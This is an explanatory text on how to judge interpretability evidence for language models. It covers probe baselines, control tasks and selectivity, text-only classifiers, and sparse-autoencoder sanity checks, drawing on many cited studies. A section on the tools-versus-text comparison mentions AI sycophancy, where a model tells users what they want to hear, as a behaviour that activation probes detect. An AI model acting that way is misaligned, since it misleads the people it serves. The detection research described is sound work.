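Some researchers choose an intermediate baseline to isolate one step of a computation. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, did this with Othello-GPT, a model trained on the moves of the board game Othello. A move can flip an opponent's discs to the mover's color, so the board depends on more than who placed each disc. Garg's baseline recorded when each square was played and by whom, but ignored flips. When linear probes labeled squares black, white or empty, adding the activations to the baseline changed the accuracy from 0.768 to 0.767. When the labels were "mine", "theirs"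 or "empty", relative to the player about to move, adding the activations raised the accuracy from 0.808 to 0.989. Linear probes can therefore recover the effect of the flips from the activations, but only relative to the current player.

When the baseline is the full text, an activation may beat a weak text classifier because the target model has already processed the text. That processing, like decryption, can make information easier to use without adding any. *Data Checklist* (2024) notes the same of computed features in general. Such a gain over the baseline therefore isn't evidence of a processing-level fact.

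A natural check is to compare the activations with a stronger text baseline. In Jung and colleagues' study, embeddings of only the recent part of the story predicted the next event better than either main text baseline for three of the four models. The activations still scored higher, but by a smaller margin than in the main comparison.

Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, measured how the gain from a probe's score shrinks as the baseline improves. They predicted whether Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B had answered cybersecurity questions incorrectly. Their baseline combined the prompt, the chosen answer, its surface features, its text and signals from generation, such as token probabilities and agreement between repeated samples. They added the probe's score to this baseline and measured the change in AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random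 error above a random correct answer.

For Llama's multiple-choice answers, the probe raised AUROC by 0.060 when the text part of the baseline contained only the option the model selected. But Llama usually explained its choice, and when the researchers added its full response to the baseline, the gain fell to 0.039. The combined detector hardly improved, from 0.806 to 0.808, so most of what the response added to the baseline was already available through the probe. Qwen usually answered with just a letter, and the probe's gain barely changed, from 0.029 to 0.028.

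Reporting only the gain can make a probe look more useful simply because the baseline is poor. When Li, Ma and Wang removed the generation signals, the gain from the probe grew, but the final detector got worse. They recommend reporting four numbers: the baseline's score, the probe's own score, their combined score and the gain.

How much an activation can add also depends on what is being predicted. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compares activation probes with classifiers that use only the prompt. The probes were at most 3 percentage points better at predicting whether a model would answer correctly, but 7.4 points better at predicting whether it would refuse or invent an answer. One explanation is that a question's wording largely reveals its difficulty, while refusal depends more on the model. The probes and classifiers were scored separately,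 so these differences may understate what activations would add to the prompt.

### Choosing predictors and a score

The family V should match the reader whose gain the researcher wants to measure. Linear probes may suit an automatic monitor that runs on activations. A language model that can read both the transcript and the explanation is a closer match for an auditor who reads explanations. Hewitt and colleagues recommend choosing the family for reasons independent of the results, because the family is a hypothesis about how the information is encoded. In the Othello experiment with black and white labels, linear probes gained nothing from the activations, while a nonlinear probe reached an accuracy of 0.89 from the activations alone, well above the baseline.

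A larger family can in theory extract at least as much from a source, but it also needs more data to train. Xu and colleagues prove that the estimation error is likely to stay below a limit that grows with the complexity of the family. For typical families, the limit falls in proportion to the square root of the number of examples, so halving it takes about four times as much data. An overly simple family has a tighter limit but may miss the relationship altogether. (Control tasks check a related danger, that a powerful probe learns the task by itself.)

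Log loss, the score used in the definitions, also detects changes that accuracy misses. If an explanation raises the probability of the correct answer from 60% to 90%, accuracy stays the same, but the loss falls by 0.58 bits. AUROC depends only on how a detector ranks the cases, so it can also miss changes in confidence. AUROC suits a monitor that flags the most suspicious 1% of conversations. Log loss is better for an auditor deciding how much to trust a single answer, because she needs accurate probabilities.

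Log loss is more sensitive to overfitting than accuracy is. Ethayarajh and colleagues trained four models on SNLI for ten passes through the data. By the end, estimated V-information was at its lowest for every model, while accuracy on new examples had declined only slightly from its peak. The models had become less certain of correct answers well before they began choosing wrong ones. A researcher should therefore stop training each of the two predictors when its loss on separate validation examples stops improving.

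### Negative and inflated estimates

The definitions use the best predictor in a family, but training may not find it. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes that there is no such guarantee for families as large as language models. Let e_B be the trained baseline predictor's excess loss over the best possible, and let e_BR be the same for the predictor that has both sources. Apart from sampling noise in the test set,

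estimated gain = I_V(R → Y | B) + e_B − e_BR

A badly trained baseline inflates the estimated gain, and a badly trained combined predictor reduces it. If the source adds little and the combined predictor overfits thousands of extra numbers, the estimate can fall below zero. The true value can't be negative, so a negative estimate means the combined predictor did worse with both sources than the baseline predictor did with one.

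Li, Ma and Wang's results show how much the training method matters. On Qwen's multiple-choice questions, a logistic regression on the activations produced a gain of 0.029. A small neural network on the same activations produced a gain of only 0.005, with a confidence interval that included zero. Such a network can closely approximate a logistic regression, so its lower gain is probably due to overfitting, as there were only 1,750 questions. On the other task, where the model had to recall identifiers for security weaknesses and attack techniques, another version of logistic regression produced a gain of −0.001.

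A weak baseline can inflate the estimated gain. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) predicts how sensitive a language model is to shortcuts in physics problems. Adding activations to a combined baseline raised AUROC from 0.705 to 0.772, an apparent gain of 0.067 whose confidence interval narrowly included zero. But a predictor fitted only to the model's entropy, a measure of its uncertainty, scored 0.727, higher than the combined baseline. Against that predictor, the gain would have been 0.045.

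Li, Ma and Wang guarded against this by comparing their combined baseline with each of its five parts. It could be no more than 0.02 worse than any part, allowing for statistical uncertainty, and they fixed that tolerance before looking at the true labels. They also estimated confidence intervals by resampling all the answers to a prompt together, because treating those answers as independent would have made the results look more certain than they were.

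Some researchers approximate V-information to avoid training new predictors. *Exploiting Contextual Knowledge in LLMs through V-usable Information based Layer Enhancement* (2025) selects a layer by how much a supporting passage changes that layer's representation. The paper acknowledges that this does not guarantee anything definite about V-information. A passage can change a representation considerably without making the correct answer easier to predict.

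### When little remains to be gained

A small gain can also mean that the baseline left little room for improvement. On the identifier task, Qwen's baseline had an AUROC of 0.989, and activations added 0.0016. On the multiple-choice task, the baseline had an AUROC of 0.820, and activations added 0.029, about 18 times as much. But activations closed a similar share of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score on both tasks, 14% and 16% respectively.

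Garg proposes dividing the gain by the headroom, which is how much better the full input can predict than the baseline can. He tested this on small models that combined the results of several simulated studies. To weight the studies correctly, a model had to infer how much their true effects varied. Garg probed the activations for the studies' total precision, using the reported sampling variances as the baseline. When he changed the data so that sampling noise dominated, the conditional gain in R² fell from 0.58 to 0.31. The headroom also fell, from 0.62 to 0.33, because the new data revealed less about the variation in true effects. The activations captured about 95% of the available improvement in both cases, so the smaller gain was not evidence of a worse representation.

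The ceiling is harder to find for real language models because nobody knows how well the best possible reader could predict a model's refusals from a transcript. If researchers set the ceiling too low, they overstate the share that the activations capture. Setting it at a perfect score avoids that error but understates the share when part of the outcome is random.

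## Checking probes with control tasks and text-only classifiers

Many studies report a probe's accuracy but not its gain over a baseline. A control task and a text-only classifier make that accuracy easier to interpret. The control task shows how much the probe can learn by itself, and the classifier shows how much of the score a reader could get from the input alone.

### How a probe can memorize words

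Suppose a researcher trains a probe to label every word in a newspaper with its part of speech, using a target model's activations. Because most words have one usual part of speech, the probe can identify the word from its activation and return the label that word had in training. It would score well even if the target model had computed nothing about grammar.

The same shortcut exists in newer work, such as Li, Ma and Wang's identifier task, where an answer counts as wrong if it contains an identifier missing from the official catalogs. A classifier given only the identifiers in Qwen's answers reached an AUROC of 0.983, because whether an identifier exists doesn't depend on the question. Their main data split allowed the same identifier in both training and test examples, so a probe on the activations at the identifier could also do well by memorizing which ones were fake.

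### Random labels and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how well a probe can memorize:

1. Draw a random label for each distinct word in the vocabulary, using the labels of the real task. "Dog" might become an adverb.
2. Relabel the text so that every occurrence of a word has that word's random label, whatever the context.
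3. Train a new probe of the same kind on the same activations to predict the random labels.
4. Subtract its accuracy from the accuracy of the original probe:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Knowledge of grammar doesn't help predict the random labels. The probe has to identify each word and memorize its label. It can only guess the labels of words that were missing from the training data, which limits control accuracy.

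Hewitt and Liang also tested dependency edges, where the probe must find the word that a given word depends on. In "She ate pizza", "pizza" depends on "ate". The answer is a position in the sentence, so a fixed label per word would not work. They randomly assigned each word one of three rules: always point to itself, to the first word or to the last word.

They ran both tasks on the first contextual layer of ELMo, using about 40,000 sentences to train the probes. The table compares simple probes with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), small neural networks with 1,000 units in each hidden layer. A bilinear probe is the equivalent of a linear probe for pairs of words. All values are percentages or differences between percentages.

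| Task | Probe | Accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech | MLP, one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Dependency edges | Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Dependency edges | MLP, one hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| Dependency edges | MLP, two hidden layers | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |

On part-of-speech tagging, the MLP was 0.1 points more accurate than the linear probe but 21.6 points better at memorizing random labels. Its tiny advantage on the real task is therefore weak evidence that ELMo encodes grammar in a form that linear probes miss. The MLPs had a larger advantage on predicting dependency edges, and Hewitt and Liang thought that ELMo might encode some information about sentence structure that a bilinear probe can't extract.

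Dropout, the usual way to restrict an MLP, randomly switches off units during training. It did not help, leaving selectivity on part of speech at 4.1. Reducing the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points.

A flexible probe may also combine features that the target model keeps separate. Hewitt and Liang's MLP probe often labeled "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, an error the linear probe made less often. They suspected that the MLP had detected the plural ending and the proper name separately, then combined them. The problem remains unresolved for probes of factual accuracy. In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026), small MLPs outperformed linear methods, but the paper leaves open whether they read a correctness signal from the model or compute one from other features.

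### How selectivity changed the ranking of layers

Hewitt and Liang compared ELMo's two contextual layers two years before the conditional probing experiment did. They also included a version of ELMo whose contextual layers had random, untrained weights:

| Activations | Linear: accuracy | Linear: selectivity | MLP: accuracy | MLP: selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained layers | 96.3 | 20.6 | 97.1 | 1.6 |
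| Layer 1 | 97.2 | 26.0 | 97.3 | 4.5 |
| Layer 2 | 96.6 | 31.4 | 97.0 | 8.8 |

Layer 1 has higher accuracy, but layer 2 has higher selectivity. Hewitt and Liang suggested this may be because words are easier to identify from layer 1. Layer 2's accuracy is barely higher than an untrained network's, but its control accuracy is about 10 points lower, so a probe on layer 2 can rely less on word identity.

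For dependency edges, layer 2 again had higher selectivity than layer 1 with the MLP probe (1.4 versus −1.0), but slightly lower selectivity with the bilinear probe (6.2 versus 6.7). Even for parts of speech, layer 2's higher selectivity doesn't prove that it encodes more grammar. Layer 1 still scored slightly higher with conditional probing.

### What selectivity leaves out

Selectivity subtracts only the probe's capacity to attach arbitrary labels to words, given these activations. The remainder doesn't measure how much of the probe's accuracy comes from the target model. A linear probe with a selectivity of 26 points may still have memorized the labels of many words, and a probe able to memorize them may have used grammatical information instead.

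Selectivity also doesn't subtract what a classifier could learn from the text. The sentence already determines a word's part of speech, so a competent reader learns nothing new about that part of speech from even a highly selective probe.

This matters more when the probe is supposed to reveal something about the model. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* tests whether probes can predict that a model will refuse to answer. All 147 of Qwen3-1.7B's refusals came on questions about events after its training data ended, and nearly every such question names a year. Even a simple probe could get part of its score by detecting recent years. It might have high selectivity because it is bad at memorizing random labels, yet still rely on a cue visible in the prompt.

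### The objection to random labels

The control task is supposed to measure the probe, but its result also depends on the network. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, found this when they replaced the probe with a prompt. They left GPT-2's weights unchanged and trained up to 200 vectors to place before the input. The input was a sentence followed by the word to label, and GPT-2's prediction for the next token was its answer. In one example, the word was "brand" and the correct next token was one that stood for "noun".

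They then compared the method with ordinary probes on part-of-speech labels, on random labels and on a copy of GPT-2 with randomly reset weights. The results are accuracies in percent:

| Method | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity | Real labels, reset network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.28 | 74.48 | 19.80 | 13.14 |
| MLP probe | 94.01 | 69.58 | 24.43 | 47.89 |
| Logistic regression | 89.56 | 48.75 | 40.81 | 38.84 |

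Prompting is the least selective method according to the control task. Results from the reset network suggest the opposite, because prompting there barely beat always guessing the most common label, which scores 12.58%. On three of the four other tasks tested, it did no better than always guessing the most common label.

Li, Cotterell and Sachan traced the conflict to the assumption that accuracy on random labels depends only on the probe. If it did, control accuracy should be about the same on any network. When they switched to the reset GPT-2, control accuracy fell from 74.48% to 7.66% for prompting and from 69.58% to 45.71% for the MLP. Control accuracy therefore depends on both the method and how easily the method can identify words from the network's activations.

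This objection limits what selectivity can show, but it doesn't establish that prompting learns nothing by itself. GPT-2's pretrained weights can't have contained the random labels, so the trained vectors must have helped to store them, though they may need a working network to do so. Li, Cotterell and Sachan suggest that such vectors act by modifying the model's processing, which random weights would disrupt. Results on the reset network may therefore understate how much prompting can memorize on the pretrained one.

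Selectivity is still useful for comparing similar probes on the same activations. Comparisons between different methods or networks are harder to interpret, so researchers should report the control accuracy as well as the difference.

### Untrained networks and description length

A network with random weights can also serve as a baseline. The researcher trains the same probe on the random network's activations and subtracts its score from the trained network's score, which removes what the probe can get from the words and the architecture alone. *Beyond Tokens in Language Models* (2025) does this with Mistral-7B when probing for a passage's genre. It calls the random network a "control task", although the labels are real, so readers need to check which kind of control a study used.

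A probe for genre might beat this baseline just because Mistral has learned what recipes and news reports look like, and a human reader can also identify the genre from the passage.

Description-length probing, the approach proposed by Voita and Titov, measures how much effort it takes to learn the labels. In one version, a sender transmits labels to someone who already has the activations. Both train the same probe on the labels sent so far and use its predictions to compress the next batch. With n₁ labels in the first batch and K possible labels, the cost is

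total bits = n₁ log₂ K + Σ −log₂ p(yᵢ | hᵢ, earlier batches)

Here yᵢ is a later label and hᵢ its activation. If two probes both reach 97% accuracy, the one that gets there with fewer examples needs fewer bits. Random labels need more bits because each new word is another item to memorize. Hewitt and Liang's results are consistent with this, since training on fewer sentences increased selectivity on part of speech. But a short description doesn't show that the information is missing from the text, which would require a comparison with the description length for a classifier that reads the text.

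### Controls for position in a chain of thought

Probes can take shortcuts other than memorizing words, so a control task should match the shortcut that a particular probe could take. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) designed controls for a probe that might exploit position.

In one experiment, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B solved 25 kinds of reasoning problem with a chain of thought. The activation at each token of the chain was then inserted into a second run, in which the model had to answer immediately. The activation was labeled "recovering" if the second run produced the correct answer, and "failed" otherwise. Linear probes trained to predict this label from the activation had an average AUROC of 0.836 for Llama and 0.796 for Qwen.

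Activations from early in a chain recover the answer more often than later ones. A probe could therefore infer the position and predict the usual success rate there. Mehrafarin and Konstas tested this with two sets of altered labels:

- The origin control gives every activation at the same position one random label. A probe can succeed only by working out where in the chain the activation came from.
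- The within-position control shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. Each position keeps its success rate, but the labels no longer match the right questions.

The table shows the average AUROC of each control probe and the selectivity, which here is a difference in AUROC.

| Model | Real labels | Origin control | Selectivity | Within-position control | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
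| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 0.615 | 0.221 | 0.552 | 0.284 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.796 | 0.599 | 0.197 | 0.532 | 0.263 |

The within-position control tests most directly whether the probes used only position. If they did, they would score about as well on the shuffled labels as on the real ones, and selectivity would be near zero. Selectivity was positive for all 50 combinations of model and task. It was lowest, at 0.042, for Qwen on questions about causation, where the real probe scored only 0.524.

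Neither control tests what a classifier could learn from the words of the question and the chain so far. If the chain has just stated the correct intermediate result, a text-only classifier might also predict that the activation will recover the answer.

### Predicting errors from the question alone

Researchers often train probes to predict whether a model will answer a question correctly. Such probes could warn of hallucinations, which are false answers presented as fact, while using little compute. Their input is usually the activation from before the model begins its answer, so the fair text-only baseline is a classifier that receives only the question.

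Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, describe several ways a classifier given only the question text can predict hallucinations. A model may be better at science than history, so the topic predicts errors. Yes-or-no questions are easier to get right by luck. Some datasets accept only one of several correct answers and count the others as hallucinations. For example, a dataset might list only physics as Daniel Bernoulli's field. The classifier can then learn which kinds of question have incomplete answer lists.

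Their Approximate Question-side Effect (AQE) measures these shortcuts together. They convert each question into a vector with sBERT, a text encoder with only 22.7 million parameters, and train a classifier on those vectors to predict whether Llama 3 8B will answer correctly. The encoder has no access to Llama and is too small to know many of the facts. The classifier's score is the AQE, and subtracting it from the score of a probe on Llama's activations estimates what Llama's own state contributes.

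Across six datasets, the AQE ranged from 0.67 to 0.83 in AUROC. On ParaRel, a dataset of factual questions, the probe scored 0.8876 and the question-only classifier 0.8261, a difference of 0.0615. Since random guessing scores 0.5, the classifier achieved 84% of the probe's improvement over chance. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama, the probe scored slightly higher, at 0.8988, but the difference was only 0.0290.

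When Seo and colleagues trained and tested on different ParaRel domains, the probe's AUROC fell to 0.7034 and the question-only score fell to 0.5755, so the difference between them doubled to 0.1279. On Explain, which asks for longer answers, the difference instead fell from 0.1528 to 0.0666 when the domains changed.

The AQE is only an approximation. A small encoder is a weak baseline, so using one can overstate the probe's contribution. Subtracting separate scores can understate it.

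### Stronger text baselines and new datasets

A better text encoder can beat the probe. *No Answer Needed* (Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) compares a linear probe on the activation at the end of the question with a classifier on OpenAI embeddings of the question, both trained on the trivia dataset TriviaQA. On new questions from the same dataset, the text classifier scored higher for five of the six models, all except the largest, Llama 3.3 70B. For Llama 3.1 8B, it scored 0.852 and the probe scored 0.804.

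The probes usually transferred better than the text classifiers. On questions about which country a city belongs to, the probe for Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.732 and the text classifier 0.663. On simple arithmetic, they scored 0.858 and 0.528. For all six models, the probe also scored higher on the birth years of notable people, but neither method predicted success well on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems.

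Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that activations contain a signal of the model's competence that is absent from the meaning of the question. The transfer results make this plausible but don't prove it. A text classifier trained on trivia may fail on arithmetic because it has never seen arithmetic questions, even if a better-trained classifier could predict their difficulty from the text. The probe's better transfer is useful either way to an auditor who must monitor unfamiliar questions.

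Another language model given the same question can provide a stricter baseline. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict one model's errors from either its own activations or those of other models given the same question. On the full test sets, the model's own activations had little or no consistent advantage. But models tend to get the same questions right, agreeing on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematical ones, so another model's uncertainty can stand in for the target model's.

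To remove this effect, Ashuach and colleagues looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On factual questions, the target model's own activations now had an AUROC advantage of 0.015 to 0.034 for the three main models, averaged over layers. On mathematical questions, they had no reliable advantage. This suggests that a model's activations carry some information about which facts that particular model can recall, while the difficulty of a mathematical problem can mostly be predicted from any capable model's activations.

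An auditor shouldn't expect the same gain on ordinary questions as on disagreements. On disagreements, by design, whatever a probe has learned about the other model's success favors the wrong prediction, which puts that probe at a disadvantage.

Another approach compares several answers to the same question, so that the question can't explain the difference. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports that activations from early in the reasoning added little across questions once the baseline included question difficulty, but could still distinguish correct from incorrect answers to the same question. The text of those answers may already differ by that point, so the baseline also needs to include what the model has written so far.

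*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* found that the advantage of activations over prompts for telling refusals from wrong answers varied between models. The probe for Gemma 2 2B beat the best of four prompt-based classifiers by 16.3 percentage points. For Llama 3.2 3B, the margin was only 2.2 points, within the variation between test folds. Small margins deserve extra caution because the study compared the best of many layers with the best of only four baselines, which can put the probe slightly ahead even if the activations add nothing. Choosing the layer on separate data avoids this bias.

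### When the text classifier only counts words

Some studies use a much weaker text baseline, TF-IDF, which represents a text by how often each word occurs and gives more weight to rare words. It ignores most of the word order, but it is a quick way to check whether a probe's task is too easy.

For sycophancy, where a model tells users what they want to hear, a text-only classifier came close to matching the activation probes. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) trained a TF-IDF classifier on the models' responses. For Gemma 3 12B, the classifier reached an AUROC of 0.97 on factual questions and 0.91 on opinions, only 0.01 to 0.03 below the probes. For Llama 3.1 8B, it reached 0.88 and 0.84, which was 0.03 to 0.08 below. The difference for Llama shows that the activations contain something word counts miss. The paper goes further and takes it as a sign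 that they contain something not recoverable from the text, but a language model reading the same responses might close the gap.

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), by contrast, a TF-IDF classifier, which uses only weighted word counts, did significantly worse than the activation probe at flagging high-stakes conversations. But a careful reader can often judge the stakes of a conversation from its text, so the result supports using the probe as a low-compute monitor more than it supports a claim that the activations contain information the text doesn't reveal.

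### Reading a results table

The table below combines probe, text-only and control scores. The probe and text-only scores are Seo and colleagues' AUROCs for Llama 3 8B on ParaRel. The control scores are invented for illustration. The control task gives each person or thing named in the questions a random label, "correct" or "incorrect", and keeps that label whenever the name recurs.

| Test questions | Probe | Control (invented) | Text-only |
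|---|---|---|---|
| Same domains as in training | 0.8876 | 0.64 | 0.8261 |
| New domains | 0.7034 | 0.51 | 0.5755 |

In the first row, selectivity is about 0.25. The probe can memorize some names, but it does much better on the real labels than on random ones. This is still weak evidence that Llama's activations encode whether it can answer correctly, because a small text-only encoder with no access to Llama scores within 0.0615 of the probe.

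In the second row, the control score is close to chance. This is weak evidence about the probe's capacity, because few names from the training questions would recur in new domains, so memorizing them would barely help. The text-only score is more informative. It falls by 0.25 and the probe's by 0.18, so the probe relied heavily on the domain but also learned something that transfers better than the encoder's features.

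The table supports the practical claim that the probe predicts Llama's errors better than a small text encoder does, especially in new domains. To claim that the activations add information beyond the question, the researcher should use conditional probing with the best available question-only baseline, which should include a language model about as capable as Llama. On Ashuach and colleagues' full test sets, such models nearly matched the target model's own activations, so much of the 0.0615 difference could disappear.

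## Checking sparse dictionaries against random networks and token identity

An SAE feature gets its label from passages that activate it, so researchers usually check the label by testing whether it predicts which other passages activate the feature. But a label can score very well on this test when the feature tracks a single word, and even networks with random weights yield many such features.

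### How a feature gets a label and a score

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a typical procedure:

1. Pick a feature and collect up to 15 of the passages that activate it most strongly.
2. Show these passages to a language model, which writes a short label such as "math expressions".
3. Build a test set of 50 passages that activate the feature, at varying strengths, and 50 random passages that don't.
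4. Give the label and the test passages to a separate language model, which predicts whether each passage activates the feature.
5. Report the share of correct predictions. Guessing scores 0.5.

In a variant called fuzzing, the researcher marks certain tokens in each passage, and the model judges whether those tokens activate the feature. In an older method, the model predicts how strongly the feature activates at each token, and the researcher correlates the predictions with the true values. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) used the older method on a small model in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. A feature labeled as responding to the letter W and words beginning with it scored 0.55, while one labeled "legal terms and court case references" scored 0.19.

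A feature is easy to predict when it tracks a surface property of the text. If it activates only on the word "papers", a label that names the word should score close to 1, even though anyone reading the transcript can already see where the word occurs.

In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) object that labels written this way describe what the passages have in common, not what the feature represents. They instead trained a language model to write a label from the feature's vector alone. But they trained it on labels that other models had inferred from activating passages, and measured success by agreement with more labels of that kind, so the vector-based labels may have the same problem.

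### A precedent in image recognition

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) found a similar weakness in explanations of image classifiers. A saliency map highlights the pixels that supposedly mattered most to a network's decision. Researchers often judged these maps by eye, and a map that outlined the bird in a photo looked convincing.

Adebayo and colleagues first replaced the network's weights with random values, layer by layer from the output back, and checked whether the maps changed. In a second test, they trained a network on shuffled labels. It memorized more than 95% of its training labels but did no better than chance on new images. If the maps explained what a network had learned, this network's maps should have differed from the original's.

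Two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, produced almost the same maps no matter how many layers were randomized. Plain gradients and GradCAM passed both tests. Results for a third group, which includes integrated gradients, depended on the measure. The bird remained visible in these maps after several blocks of layers were randomized, but the signs, which show whether a pixel counted for or against the decision, became uncorrelated with the original almost immediately.

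The maps that failed looked much like the output of an edge detector, an image filter that uses neither a trained model nor training data. They looked plausible because they traced outlines in the input. Such a map can't help debug a network, because it would look the same if the network had learned nothing.

### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the same idea to SAEs. They used five sizes of Pythia, a family of open language models, with 70 million, 160 million, 410 million, 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. For each size, they trained SAEs on activations from five versions of the network:

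- the ordinary trained model;
- the model with all its weights replaced by random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the originals in each weight matrix;
- the same, but with the trained embeddings (the tokens' starting vectors) left in place;
- the model as it was before training began;
- a control, in which the weights were trained but every occurrence of a token got a new random starting vector.

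In the random networks, a word still has the same starting vector each time it appears. In the control it doesn't.

Each SAE had 64 times as many features as the activation had dimensions, with 32 features active at a time. Heap and colleagues used Llama 3.1 70B to label 100 features per SAE and to perform the fuzzing test, which they scored by AUROC. For the largest Pythia model, the scores of the trained and random networks overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. At the smallest model size, the random networks scored lower than the trained one, but the gap narrowed as the models grew.

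Explained variance, the share of the variation in activations that the SAE reproduces, showed a similar pattern, with the random networks generally closer to the trained model than to the control. Another common metric is how much worse the model predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activation. It can't settle the comparison, because a random network predicts text very badly with or without the replacement.

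More training data for the SAEs didn't change these results. Heap and colleagues also trained a deliberately poor SAE, with only twice as many features as the activation had dimensions and only 4 active at a time. Its reconstructions were clearly worse, but its label scores were about the same. A high label score is therefore only weak evidence that the dictionary captures most of what is in the activations.

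### Measuring how abstract a feature is

Heap and colleagues did find a difference when they measured how widely each feature's activation is spread over different tokens. They took the share of a feature's total activation that falls on each token in its strongest passages and computed the entropy of these shares. This token entropy is zero if the feature activates on only one token. In the trained model, token entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract properties. In the random networks, it was generally lower and didn't rise in this way.

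The control's features had high entropy but no discernible pattern, so high entropy alone isn't a sign of abstraction. Heap and colleagues therefore plotted entropy against label score. In the random networks, features spread over more tokens tended to have lower scores. Only the trained model also had features with high entropy and high scores, which responded to many different words that one label could still describe.

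These features come from the 6.9-billion-parameter model, with the labels shortened:

| Network | Layer | Label | Token entropy | Label score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 4 | The color "black" | 0.096 | 0.993 |
| Trained | 20 | Parts of personal names, especially surnames | 0.639 | 0.900 |
| Trained | 28 | Fragments of words | 0.423 | 0.713 |
| Random, trained embeddings | 16 | The token "record" | 0.001 | 0.969 |
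| Random, trained embeddings | 12 | Body parts or objects held in the hand | 0.030 | 0.917 |
| Control | 8 | Prepositions and articles | 0.580 | 0.532 |

All five sample passages for the feature labeled as body parts contain the word "hand", three of them in the phrase "on the other hand". The label sounds like a concept, but it probably scores well because it leads the predictor to that word. The opposite error occurs in layer 28 of the trained model, where all five sample passages for the "fragments of words" feature mention the company Procter & Gamble. A better label might have scored much higher. Because the score measures how well a particular label works, it can make a feature look more or less meaningful than it is.

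### What the similar scores mean

One interpretation is that label scores don't measure learned computation. In the LessWrong discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, a commenter argues that the scores are similar because SAEs on random networks still find single-token features, which are the easiest kind to label. Heap and colleagues' published examples fit this account. Each of the first nine features they show from random networks activates on the same token in all three of its strongest passages.

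The discussion also mentions an experiment Anthropic published in 2023 on a one-layer model with random weights. The SAE found many single-token features, and the researchers couldn't make much sense of the others. Another commenter blames the evaluation method and would bet that good SAEs find much worse features in random networks than in trained ones.

Another interpretation is that random networks really do preserve interpretable structure from the text. Part of a token's starting vector survives, because layers add to it instead of replacing it. Suppose that vector is a mixture of a few features, x = Dz, where the columns of D are the features and most entries of z are zero. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives

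Wx = (WD)z

The result is still a mixture of a few features with the same weights z, and only the directions have changed.

Random networks may also make their inputs look more structured. When Heap and colleagues passed artificial data through a small random network, SAEs could represent the outputs almost as sparsely when the inputs were noise as when they were mixtures of a few features. Word vectors also became easier to represent sparsely after passing through such a network. Heap and colleagues leave open whether full-sized random models matter more for preserving structure in the input or for adding sparsity.

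Both interpretations can be true. An SAE may correctly find that a random network's activations encode the current word, and the label may correctly name that word. The high score is accurate, but it isn't evidence of something the model learned. The control supports this account, because scores fell to chance when words no longer had fixed starting vectors, even though the weights were trained. Heap and colleagues claim only that average label scores can't show that SAEs found what trained models have learned, not that SAEs miss it.

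### Random dictionaries on a trained model

Korznikov and colleagues kept the target model and randomized parts of the SAE instead. An SAE's encoder determines how active each feature is, and its decoder contains the vector that each feature contributes to the reconstruction. They compared fully trained SAEs with three baselines, mainly on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. In the first, the decoder's vectors were random and fixed. In the second, they started out random and could move only slightly, keeping a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting positions. In the third, the encoder was random and fixed, except for the thresholds at which features became active.

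The SAE whose decoder could move only slightly had an average label score of 0.88, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained one. Korznikov and colleagues concluded from such results that existing metrics aren't enough to show that an SAE has found meaningful features.

The comparison is less damaging to SAEs than it looks from these numbers. The 0.88 comes from an SAE with a fully trained encoder, and its decoder could also learn a good deal. A vector that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting direction can still reach 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to the starting one, while two random vectors in 2,304 dimensions have a similarity near zero. When the encoder was random, so that chance largely determined which texts activated a feature, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7. Reconstruction also suffered more when either the encoder or the decoder was completely fixed. For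 one type of SAE, explained variance was then about 0.6, compared with 0.79 with the slightly movable decoder and 0.85 with full training.

Their test on artificial data doesn't depend on these baselines. They built vectors from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time and some far more common than others. All four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all among the most common. The fourth recovered 43%. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well from the wrong features.

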